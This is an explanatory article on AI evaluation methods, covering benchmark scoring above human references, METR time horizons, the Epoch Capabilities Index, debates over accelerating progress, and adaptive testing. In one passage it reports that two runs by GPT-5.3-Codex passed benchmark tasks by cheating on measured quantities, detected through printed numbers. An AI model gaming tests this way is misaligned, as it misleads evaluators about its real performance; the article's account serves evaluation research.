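Dong and colleagues propose a score that continues to rise after a model beats the human reference. Let J be the quantity a task measures, such as a program's running time, J_base a weak baseline and J_ref the reference solution's result. They derive the formula in four steps:

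1. The score shouldn't depend on the unit of measurement, so it can depend only on the ratio x = J/J_base.
2. Successive improvements should add up. If one change multiplies the ratio by x and another by y, the credit for both should be f(xy) = f(x) + f(y).
3. The only continuous functions with this property have the form f(x) = k × ln(x).
4. Setting k to 1/ln(J_ref/J_base) gives the reference solution a score of 1.

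The result is

score = ln(J/J_base) / ln(J_ref/J_base)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3. A solution that fails the basic check for correctness gets 0 however fast it is.

Suppose that a program takes 100 seconds and an expert has reduced this to 50. A model that gets it down to 25 seconds scores ln(0.25)/ln(0.5), which is 2. Other running times give these results:

| Running time | Pass/fail at the expert's time | Clipped log-ratio score |
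|---|---|---|
| 120 seconds | fail | 0 |
| 80 seconds | fail | 0.32 |
| 50 seconds | pass | 1 |
| 25 seconds | pass | 2 |
| 5 seconds | pass | 3 (4.3 without the limit) |

A linear score would depend on whether the evaluator measured time saved or speed gained. The 25-second program saves 1.5 times as many seconds as the expert's, but its gain in speed is three times as large. The logarithmic score is 2 with either measure.

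The score limit of 3 prevents one task from dominating the average. Without it, if an expert had made a program only 0.1% faster, a model that doubled the program's speed would score 693. On ALE-Bench, the limit affected 4% of runs, and raising or removing it did not change the groups.

The second step of the derivation is a choice to give every halving of running time equal credit. Going from 100 seconds to 50 earns the same as going from 10 to 5, though it saves ten times as much time. A user with one slow program may care more about the seconds saved. Equal gains in score also may not reflect equal gains in capability, since each halving may be harder than the last.

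### Where extra credit doesn't help

Results on other benchmarks were mixed. The last two columns give the number of groups among the top ten models, or among all seven for SWE-fficiency:

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Pass/fail | Credit above the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 47.8% | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune (faster algorithms) | 70.6% | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (faster software projects) | 36.3% | 4 | 4 |
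| MLE-bench (machine-learning contests) | 10.8% | 4 | 3 |

On SWE-fficiency, pass/fail scoring already separated the seven models, and partial credit for results below the reference separated them slightly better, into five groups. The benchmark's official score is continuous, but it put all seven in one group because it uses a type of average dominated by failed tasks. On MLE-bench, few runs beat the reference, and a few extreme results made the scores noisier. Extra credit for beating the reference is useful mainly when many runs have reached the reference.

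Many tasks also have no quantity to grade. Dong and colleagues examined all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, and found that only 18 compare a measured quantity with a cut-off. In one of them, the agent must speed up a database query. The test measures the query's running time, checks that it is below the limit and discards the measurement.

They found no such tasks in samples of 30 from SWE-bench Verified, 30 from a version of OSWorld and 20 from a customer-service benchmark, although samples this small could miss them even if they made up to 10–15% of a benchmark. A bug fix usually either works or doesn't. Its code can still be well or badly written, but a person has to judge that. METR (2026) had maintainers of three of the SWE-bench projects review agents' patches and found that the maintainers would have rejected many that passed the tests.

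For 13 of the Terminal-Bench tasks with a measured quantity, researchers changed the tests to print it and ran four models three times on each task. Pass/fail marking couldn't separate three of the models, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a task about speeding up a portfolio calculation, all their runs passed, but Opus made the program a median of 10.9 times as fast, while the other two made it only 1.3 times as fast. The evidence that a score based on the measured quantities can rank the three is weak. It separated Opus from Gemini only narrowly (p = 0.031), and not at all when the researchers left out failed runs.

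Models can also game measured quantities. Two runs by a fourth model, GPT-5.3-Codex, passed by cheating, and both stood out because of the printed numbers. A benchmark that gives higher scores for more extreme results increases the incentive to cheat, so it needs stricter checks than a pass/fail test.

### Estimating capability from solved items

When two models solve the same item, the transcripts of their work may still differ. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs and other institutes, tests whether these transcripts can reveal which model is more capable. It covers science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

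The researchers simulated saturation with older results. For each half-year, they used the models from the previous half-year as references and set aside the items that the best three references had all solved. They then tried to predict how newer models would do on the remaining, harder items, using only transcripts of correct solutions to the easy ones.

The best method was pairwise judging:

1. Show a language model two correct solutions to the same item and ask which came from the more capable model. Then ask again with the order reversed.
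2. Do this for pairs of reference models, whose capabilities are known, to find how strongly the judge's preferences follow differences in capability. This gives a sensitivity, k.
3. Compare each new model with the references and convert its wins and losses into an estimate.

For one reference model, the estimate is

new model's capability = reference's capability + ln((wins + 1)/(losses + 1)) / k

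If the judge prefers the new model in 75 of 100 comparisons and k is 0.8, the new model is about 1.3 units more capable than the reference. The method combines many such estimates and gives more weight to the more precise ones.

In one example, two models answered a physics question correctly. The weaker one, gpt-oss-20b, used a standard result from memory, while the stronger one, GLM-5.2, derived that result. The judge preferred GLM-5.2's solution regardless of which solution it saw first. When the judge rated the solutions separately on a scale of 1 to 10, it gave both a 6.

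Over 16 newer models, pairwise judging had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the scores. The typical error, which is the square root of this figure, fell by a factor of about 2.3, from 1.2 units to 0.5. The baseline was easy to beat. All the new models had solved the items provided, so it gave each of them the average capability of the previous half-year's models. Someone who assumed that new models would improve at the usual rate would probably have beaten it too.

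Separate ratings and statistical analyses of the text, including its length, did not reliably beat the baseline, so the judge was probably responding to more than length. Pairwise judging was significantly better than the baseline only in coding and cybersecurity. It also depends on seeing a model's reasoning, which many companies hide. In coding, hiding the reasoning raised the error from 0.18 to 0.62, though the method still beat the baseline for all six closed models tested.

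The method failed badly when the first reasoning models appeared in early 2025. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the mathematical capability of five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. On the simple item response curve, an underestimate of 2.5 units means predicting an 8% chance of success on an item the model passes half the time. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts roughly halved the squared error but left it far above the error for ordinary models.

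Estimates from transcripts are more useful for comparing models that work in similar ways than for assessing a new type of model. But evaluators most need these estimates when a new type of model arrives and existing benchmarks are too easy for it. A low estimate is therefore poor evidence that a new model lacks a dangerous ability.

### Ceiling or stall

When scores stop rising, evaluators can first check the items that the best models still fail. If most of those items are faulty, the benchmark is near its practical ceiling, and the plateau is weak evidence that the models have stopped improving. The evidence is stronger if the items are sound, because the models still have room to score higher.

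It also helps to check whether different models fail the same items. On the official SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, the best agent solved 396 problems (79%), but the top ten together solved 449. Agents may have passed some of the extra 53 by luck or because the tests were weak, but 79% was probably still not the highest score the benchmark could measure.

Changing the testing conditions can reveal that a stall in scores comes from elicitation. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that models did significantly better after Epoch upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026. Liu and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 problems depending on the harness. A plateau among agents that use similar software may therefore reflect a limit of the software.

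Evaluators can also look for progress on harder tests of the same skill. The rise from 23.3% to 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro is evidence against a general stall in coding, though the faulty tasks make the size of the gain uncertain. If scores on several harder tests also stopped rising, and new models didn't solve the tasks they already passed any faster or more cheaply, a real stall would be the better explanation.

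Sometimes the original benchmark can no longer measure improvement. Claude Opus 5 scored 97% on SWE-bench Verified, leaving 15 problems unsolved, and the next two models on the Vals AI list were within four problems of it. Later models would score about the same whether they improved greatly or not at all. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models.

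## Time horizons, capability indexes and the disputed speed-up of 2024

Models approach the maximum score on most benchmarks within a few years, so no single benchmark can show how fast AI has progressed over a decade. Researchers have two main ways to track progress across successive tests. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take people. Epoch AI combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one index. On both measures, progress sped up in 2024, but researchers dispute whether models began improving faster or the speed-up came from changes in the measures.

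### How METR calculates a time horizon

To find the length of a task, METR pays skilled professionals to do it and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent then attempts the task six to eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails. If a task has a graded score, METR converts it with a cut-off set at human performance. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

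Here t is the task length and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. The slope, β, determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and a slope of 1, a model passes 67% of attempts at one-hour tasks and 33% at four-hour tasks. The formula is the item response curve with the logarithm of human time in place of item difficulty.

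A model with a 50% time horizon of a given length may consistently pass some tasks of that length and consistently fail others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 passed about a third on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon therefore mainly describes what share of tasks a model can do, rather than its chance of success on each one, and retrying a task from the failing third would not help.

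The same pattern holds for other models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. In 83% of model-task pairs, every attempt had the same result, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. Repeated attempts at a task therefore add little information, and the precision of a time horizon estimate depends mostly on how many different tasks the suite contains.

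### Near the end of the task suite

METR's estimates become less certain as a model's time horizon approaches the length of the longest tasks in the test suite. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but none was longer than 30 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on the model's capabilities.

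Results on short tasks can also distort the estimate for a strong model. METR (2026) showed this by altering Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved the model's results. Opus's few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which moved the point where it crosses 50% success to longer tasks.

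A handful of tasks can change a time horizon just as much. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from removing just five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, so the horizon probably fell because few tasks are hard enough to affect the estimate.

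The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because an error that makes all tasks look twice as long doubles every horizon without changing the growth rate. The growth rate would change if METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which the available data can't rule out.

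*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's measurements in November with new, harder tasks. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. The horizon doubled about every 3.6 months, or grew about tenfold in a year.

### The wait for reliability

METR also reports an 80% horizon for people who need reliable results. Comparing it with the 50% horizon gives a simple estimate of how long users will have to wait before models can reliably do tasks they now complete half the time.

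Suppose that the 80% horizon is r times shorter than the 50% horizon, and that both double every D months. After T months, each has grown by a factor of 2^(T/D). The 80% horizon reaches the original 50% horizon when this factor equals r, so

lag = D × log₂(r)

With r = 5 and D = 3.6, the lag is 8.4 months. On METR's curve, r equals 4^(1/β), because an 80% chance of success means odds of four to one.

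The range of four to six given earlier, from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, covers models up to early 2025, and the table adds later ones. The GPT-5 figures come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, and the Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The Opus 4.6 figures follow from METR's study of modelling choices.

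| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | r | Lag if D is 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 9 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 | 12 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with its own slope | 12 h | about 1 h 10 min | about 10 | 12 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with one slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min | about 5 | 9 months |

From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled, but the 80% horizon grew by only two minutes. This is weak evidence that reliability had stalled, because a few failures on trivial tasks can noticeably change the slope fitted to a single model. The fit with one slope for all models best predicted results on tasks that METR had held back. Eight or nine months is therefore a better estimate of the lag than twelve.

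The same curve gives the wait for higher success rates. These are the lags in months, again with a doubling time of 3.6 months:

| Success rate needed | r = 5 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 12 |
| 90% | 13 | 19 |
| 99% | 28 | 40 |

The last row is an extrapolation. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. The calculation also assumes that r stays constant. In METR's original data the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204, so the assumption was reasonable up to early 2025.

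### How Epoch joins tests together

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the item response curve to whole benchmarks instead of single items:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, assigns each model a single capability value and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. It estimates all of these together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models were tested on only some of the benchmarks, so the method relies on the models that were tested on several.

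Suppose that three models have these scores:

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 12% |
| B | 73% | 50% |
| C | not tested | 88% |

If the old test has a slope of 1, B is one unit more capable than A, because the curve rises from 50% to 73% in one unit. On the new test, A scores 12% and B scores 50%. At a slope of 1, that difference in scores would require a gap of two units, so the new test must have a slope of 2. C's score of 88% then places it one unit above B and two above A, although C never took the old test.

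Epoch's researchers excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks so that the tests would overlap enough. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. GPT-5 scored 2.65 in the original paper and about 150 on the public index because Epoch changed the scale.

The index has some weaknesses because it uses whole benchmarks. A benchmark split into two halves of similar difficulty would count twice. The newest benchmarks may also seem harder than they are, because most of their scores are close to zero, where the curve is nearly flat. And one number can't describe a model with uneven skills. Claude models, for example, do better than the index predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which tests the use of images.

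### The bend in the spring of 2024

The researchers fitted a line with one bend to the capabilities of the best models. The bend came in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before it and by 0.689 afterwards, or 1.95 times as fast.

The statistical evidence for this speed-up is modest. The researchers counted an increase as an acceleration only if it was at least twofold, so the 1.95-fold increase fell just short. When they ran the method on simulated data in which progress never sped up, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

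The doubling time of METR's time horizons fell from seven months to about four at about the same time. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, was well above METR's long-run trend (p = 0.006). A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, puts the growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Its author expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. The doubling time of 3.6 months that METR reported in November 2026 shows no slowdown yet.

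Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that the index and the time horizon give essentially the same picture with different vertical axes. A straight line on the index corresponds to exponential growth in horizons, and the index predicts the logarithm of a model's horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85). If so, their agreement is weaker evidence of a speed-up than agreement between independent measures would be, because a fault in the tests could have produced the apparent speed-up in both.

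### How tests could bend the line

As models improve, researchers replace easy tests with harder ones. If the harder tests also have higher discrimination, meaning that the same gain in capability raises scores more, progress may seem to speed up after the switch. Lewis suggests that this could explain the apparent speed-up of 2024, but calls the evidence inconclusive.

Steeper tests alone wouldn't distort Epoch's index, because the method estimates a separate slope for each benchmark. But it also assumes that all benchmark curves have the same shape, apart from their position and steepness. In the example of the three models, the new test's slope is estimated from A and B, which are both on the lower half of its curve. If the real curve is twice as steep in the upper half, C's gain over B is only half a unit, but the index shows a full unit.

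The assumed curve also determines which gains count as equal. On a test with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% counts as one unit of progress, and so does going from 88% to 95%. Without the assumption that all tests have the same curve shape, the scores show only which models are better, not by how much.

Lewis concedes that another reasonable curve would leave the broad trend much the same, since the index has a correlation of about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models. But that correlation doesn't show whether the trend bent, because a line that doubles its slope halfway along still has a correlation of 0.99 with a straight one.

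Treating capability as proportional to the time horizon gives odd results. In Lewis's example, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, from about 5 hours to 12, would be a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI. Most people therefore look at the logarithm of the horizon, so that every doubling counts as an equal step.

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same difficulty for AI systems, letting the data determine the relationship. Over most of the range, difficulty rose by similar amounts with each doubling, but between 2 and 30 minutes it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This is a threshold effect in the time scale itself, since a small gain in capability moves a model's time horizon across the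 whole flat stretch.

The flat stretch probably doesn't explain the bend, even though models from the GPT-4 era were in it. METR fits its curve as if every doubling of task length were equal, which smooths over that stretch. As a result, METR's published horizons match Nguyen and Fithian's direct estimates of capability almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than they match the corrected horizons, so METR's chart was already close to a chart of capability on its tasks. However, the capability estimates also assume a logistic curve, so Lewis's objection to equal steps applies to them too.

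Nguyen and Fithian point out that, beyond the current range of up to 30 hours, difficulty could flatten out again or climb steeply as tasks get longer. If week-long tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than day-long ones, horizons would rise sharply without much change in the models.

### Evidence that the models changed

Epoch AI found acceleration on three separate measures, but didn't find the same speed-up on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems that gives models no access to external tools. Those three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can use reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch suggests that developers hadn't focused their training on the WeirdML setup, and that progress may have sped up less where answers are hard to check.

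This pattern is some evidence that the acceleration was real but narrow, because the speed-up appears where a known change in training would have produced it. But WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so Epoch could easily have missed a speed-up there.

Reasoning models explain the timing less well. Every model that raised the top of the index after October 2024 was a reasoning model, but the fitted bend came in spring 2024, several months before the first of them. The fitting method may explain this gap. It allows for a bend but not a sudden jump, so if reasoning models caused a jump in late 2024, the best-fitting line would start to turn upwards before it.

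A real speed-up in coding and mathematics is the more likely explanation, since it has a known cause and the fast growth in horizons has continued on METR's new tasks. Its size is much less certain, because "twice as fast" assumes that a unit on the index represented the same amount of capability in 2023 as in 2025, which neither group has shown. The growth in horizons doesn't require this assumption if readers take it only as growth in the length of software tasks that models can complete.

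### A further speed-up at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR reported a more recent acceleration. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

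The comparison period begins at about the time of the disputed bend, so this would be a second acceleration. If both accelerations were real and the two indexes were comparable, the best models would now be improving 3.7 times as fast as in early 2024 (1.95 × 1.9). The estimate of the second acceleration is steadier than the ratio of 2.66 given for Claude Mythos Preview in the discussion of rate triggers, because that ratio depended on a single pair of releases.

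The result depends heavily on how METR did the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave ratios from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would have exaggerated the later rise, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

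METR's estimate also relies on evidence that outsiders can't check. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that most of the evidence METR found most informative was redacted by Anthropic, which said it was protecting information that could help its competitors. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

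Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI's help with research, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors without human help, less than a year away. That forecast holds only if the acceleration continues and spreads beyond well-specified tasks, and an index of benchmark scores can't establish either.

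Time horizons don't clearly show the second acceleration. If the logarithm of the horizon rises linearly with the index, progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate should have cut a doubling time of four months to about two. METR's November figure is 3.6 months, but it covers all developers, for which the index gives a ratio of only 1.4. It also comes from a trend fitted over a longer period, which responds slowly to a change in the latest year. The two results are compatible, but the horizon data don't confirm the Anthropic estimate.

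### Horizons on real work

Neither measure shows directly how much ordinary work a model can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the time horizons that benchmarks imply with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. Naam converted models' scores on the Epoch index into 80% time horizons, which were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's.

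For the best model available on 1 September 2026, the conversion gave a horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

Other evidence points the same way. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's new tasks included designing an evaluation for AI models, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.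 Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam responds to three objections: the Epoch index may not be the best measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and some real tasks are impossible. The first objection somewhat weakens the case for the largest ratios. METR's direct measurements in November gave the best public models a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours. Naam's conversion gives nearly the same number for an 80% horizon, which should be 5 to 10 times shorter than the 50% horizon. On METR's figures, the 80% horizon would be between 2.7 and 5.4 hours, or roughly 13 to 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. That gap is large, but much smaller than the ratio of 133 that Naam's conversion gives.

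The second objection can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because those compare the same models on both sides. It could explain part of the larger ratios, which compare the best model from any company with the models OpenAI and Google use.

Impossible tasks could account for much more of the gap. Suppose that 15% of the tasks people give an AI system at work can't be done at all, for example because the instructions leave out something essential. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the model then has to complete 94% of the possible ones. On METR's curve, that requires odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, which shortens the 80% horizon by the same factor that already separates it from the 50% horizon. If that factor is 5, the 80% horizon falls to a fifth of its length. If 20% of tasks were impossible, a model would have to complete every possible task to reach 80%, so it would have no meaningful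 80% horizon. With 15% impossible, the 50% horizon would fall by only about a third, so if impossible tasks explain much of the gap, it should be far smaller at a success rate of 50%.

The companies may also have counted their own employees' time, whereas METR's times come from people who are new to the project. When METR tested some of its own internal software tasks, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A task that takes an OpenAI engineer 12 minutes could therefore take one of METR's contractors between 1 and 3.6 hours. If the internal figures are in employees' time, that difference and a moderate share of impossible tasks could together account for a 33-fold gap.

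Part of the gap between how well models do on benchmarks and how well they do real work is probably a real difference in capability. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, such as those without clear feedback. The agents' results also dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

For forecasts, the size of the gap matters less than whether it is growing. If horizons on real work were always 33 times shorter than on benchmarks, the lag formula would put real work 18 months behind (3.6 × log₂ 33). Up to early 2025, METR found similar rates of progress on messier and cleaner tasks, which suggests a constant lag. Naam's data suggest a growing lag, but they cover only four months, and METR's trend predicts little more than one doubling in that time. If staff gave the models harder work as they improved, that alone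 could have hidden a doubling in horizon.

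## Test designs that separate capability from score change

Very different histories of capability can produce the same series of scores. Suppose a developer releases one model a year, and six consecutive models score 25%, 44%, 49%, 51%, 56% and 75% on a fixed test. The last two columns give two capability histories that fit these scores, in the units of the item response curve.

| Year | Score | Capability, first history | Capability, second history |
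|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 44% | 2 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 49% | 4 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 51% | 6 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 56% | 8 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 75% | 10 | 7.8 |

In the first history, half the items have difficulty 0 and half have difficulty 10, as in the earlier example of a coverage gap. The models gain two units of capability every year, and scores plateau because the test has no items between those difficulties. In the second history, the test has equal numbers of items at every whole-number difficulty from 0 to 10. Capability rises by only about 1.3 units in the three years after the second model, then by more than two units in a single year, so the plateau and jump in scores reflect real changes in capability.

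An evaluator who measured the total scores perfectly still couldn't tell which history was true. That takes a different kind of observation.

### Observations that tell the histories apart

The most direct test is to give newly written items of difficulty 5 to the models from years 3 and 4. In the first history, the pass rate on these items rises from 27% to 73%. In the second, it rises only from 48% to 52%, and no item of any difficulty would show a gain of more than about four points. Both models have to be tested because a result for the newer one alone can't show a change.

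The evaluator may not need new items if the old records list a result for each item. In the first history, the year-3 model passes half the items 98% of the time and the other half almost never. In the second, its pass rate falls gradually, from 95% at difficulty 2 to 71% at 4, 25% at 6 and 4% at 8. Over ten attempts at each item, many items will have mixed results in the second history, but few will in the first.

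Repeated attempts can also show how fast the models are improving. In the first history, the odds of passing any given item rise 7.4-fold every year. Between years 3 and 4, passes per 1,000 attempts at the hard items rise from two or three to about 18. In the second history, the odds rise only 1.2-fold that year, and passes on the hardest items go from about six per 1,000 attempts to seven.

A continuous score on the same outputs may give this information with far fewer runs. An evaluator who can see the probability a model gives to the right answer should find that the odds of that answer rise steadily in the first history and barely move between years 3 and 4 in the second. On tasks with many steps, checkpoint scores can be used the same way. This method can mislead, as the earlier evidence on multiple-choice tests shows, because the probability of a right answer can rise along with the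 probability of the wrong ones.

All these figures are based on the assumptions that one number describes capability and that every item follows the standard curve. Sun and colleagues proved that without these assumptions, repeated attempts at the old items may never reveal a gain inside a gap. New items are then the only safe choice.

A designer can reduce the ambiguity when building a test by spacing its items evenly across the range of difficulty. Sun and colleagues consider a designer who doesn't know at which difficulties one model will beat another. If the better model's lead averages ten points over that range, an evenly spaced test shows a ten-point lead wherever the lead is concentrated. With any other spacing, the test shows a smaller lead in the worst case. Their proof assumes an idealized test with items at every difficulty. A designer who cares mainly about hard tasks has good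 reason to include more of them.

### Results for each item

*Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a way to analyze per-item results across a series of models. The method orders the models and fits a rising curve to each item's pass rates. It then records where the rise reaches its midpoint and how many models its middle half covers.

In the second history, an item of difficulty 5 has pass rates of 6%, 34%, 48%, 52%, 66% and 94%, so its pass rate rises throughout the stall. No item does this in the first history, where the easy items change early and the hard ones late. The method also measures how much an item's results conflict with the ranking of the models. If weaker models pass an item that stronger ones fail, the item may have a faulty answer key or require a different skill.

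*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends two further checks. The first is whether each item separates stronger models from weaker ones. The second is factor analysis, which uses patterns in which items models tend to pass or fail together to test whether a benchmark measures the intended ability or something else, such as formatting quirks or leaked answers.

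Developers can publish these results with little effort while keeping the questions private. But the results are easy to misread. In METR's data, models mostly passed a task on every attempt or failed it on every attempt, so a lack of mixed results doesn't prove that a test has a gap.

### Adaptive testing

An adaptive test picks each item according to how the model did on the previous ones, as some computerized exams do for people. It usually works like this:

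1. Estimate the difficulty and discrimination of every item in a large bank from the results of many existing models.
2. Give the new model an item and estimate its capability from the answer.
3. Choose the item that is most informative at that capability, and update the estimate.
4. Stop after a set number of items, or once the estimate is precise enough.

For an item that the model passes with probability p,

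information = discrimination² × p × (1 − p)

standard error of the capability estimate = 1 / √(total information)

An item with a discrimination of 1 whose difficulty matches the model's ability contributes 0.25 units of information, so 100 of them give a standard error of 0.2. An item five units easier or harder contributes only 0.0066, so it takes 38 of these to provide as much information as one matched item.

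*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* tested this method on six language models, using between 61 and 94 saved copies from each model's training. Results from 102 other models supplied the item difficulties. With 50 items per benchmark, adaptive scores varied about a third as much from one copy to the next as accuracy on random items. They also better predicted how a model would rank on a second benchmark of the same skill, with an average error of 8.8 places instead of 15.2. With 500 items the errors were 8.3 and 9.1, so the method helps most on short tests. On MMLU, it did better than random selection while using a fiftieth as many items.

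Adaptive testing can also reveal progress near a ceiling. During the last 30% of one model's training, its accuracy on 500 random items from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, stayed roughly level while its adaptive score kept rising. The researchers took this as real progress, which is plausible because training was continuing, but they had no independent measure of the model's capability over that period.

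Adaptive selection also reduces the effect of faulty items, because it avoids items that distinguish poorly between stronger and weaker models, as many faulty ones do. A random selection of 100 MMLU questions included an average of 0.75 that reviewers had marked as mislabelled, compared with 0.01 for an adaptive selection.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used a pool of more than 3,000 models. Its method needed an average of 41 of HellaSwag's 5,600 items. The ability estimates differed from those based on all the items by an average of 0.157, on a scale from about −3 to 3. With 100 random items, the average difference was 0.240.

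The reduction in test items is less impressive when the estimates are converted back to percentages. Adaptive testing then needed roughly half as many items as a simple random sample for similar accuracy. On HellaSwag, the average error was 2.0 points with 41 adaptive items and 2.4 points with 100 random ones. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, it was 2.3 points with 48 adaptive items and 2.1 with 100 random ones.

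An adaptive score also measures something different from the percentage of right answers. Li and colleagues estimated the abilities of two models at 1.2 and 0.6, even though both got 83.3% on WinoGrande, another common-sense test. Jo and Wilson warn that readers can misinterpret such differences if evaluators don't explain the theory behind them. Still, the estimates seem to reflect real differences between models. Rankings by ability on grade-school word problems correlated at 0.738 with rankings on elementary mathematics questions from MMLU, compared with 0.504 for rankings by accuracy.

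### Where an adaptive test breaks down

An adaptive test can only select items from its bank, so it can't fill a gap in the bank's coverage. On the two-cluster test, every item is five units away from a model of capability 5, so the standard error of the model's capability estimate is still 1.2 after 100 items.

How serious this is depends on the stopping rule. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of medical benchmarks, describes tests that end after a fixed number of items and tests that end when the standard error drops below a limit. A fixed-length test would produce a capability estimate for the model in the gap, and a reader might not notice how imprecise it was. A test with a standard-error limit would keep running without meeting it, which would alert the evaluator to the gap.

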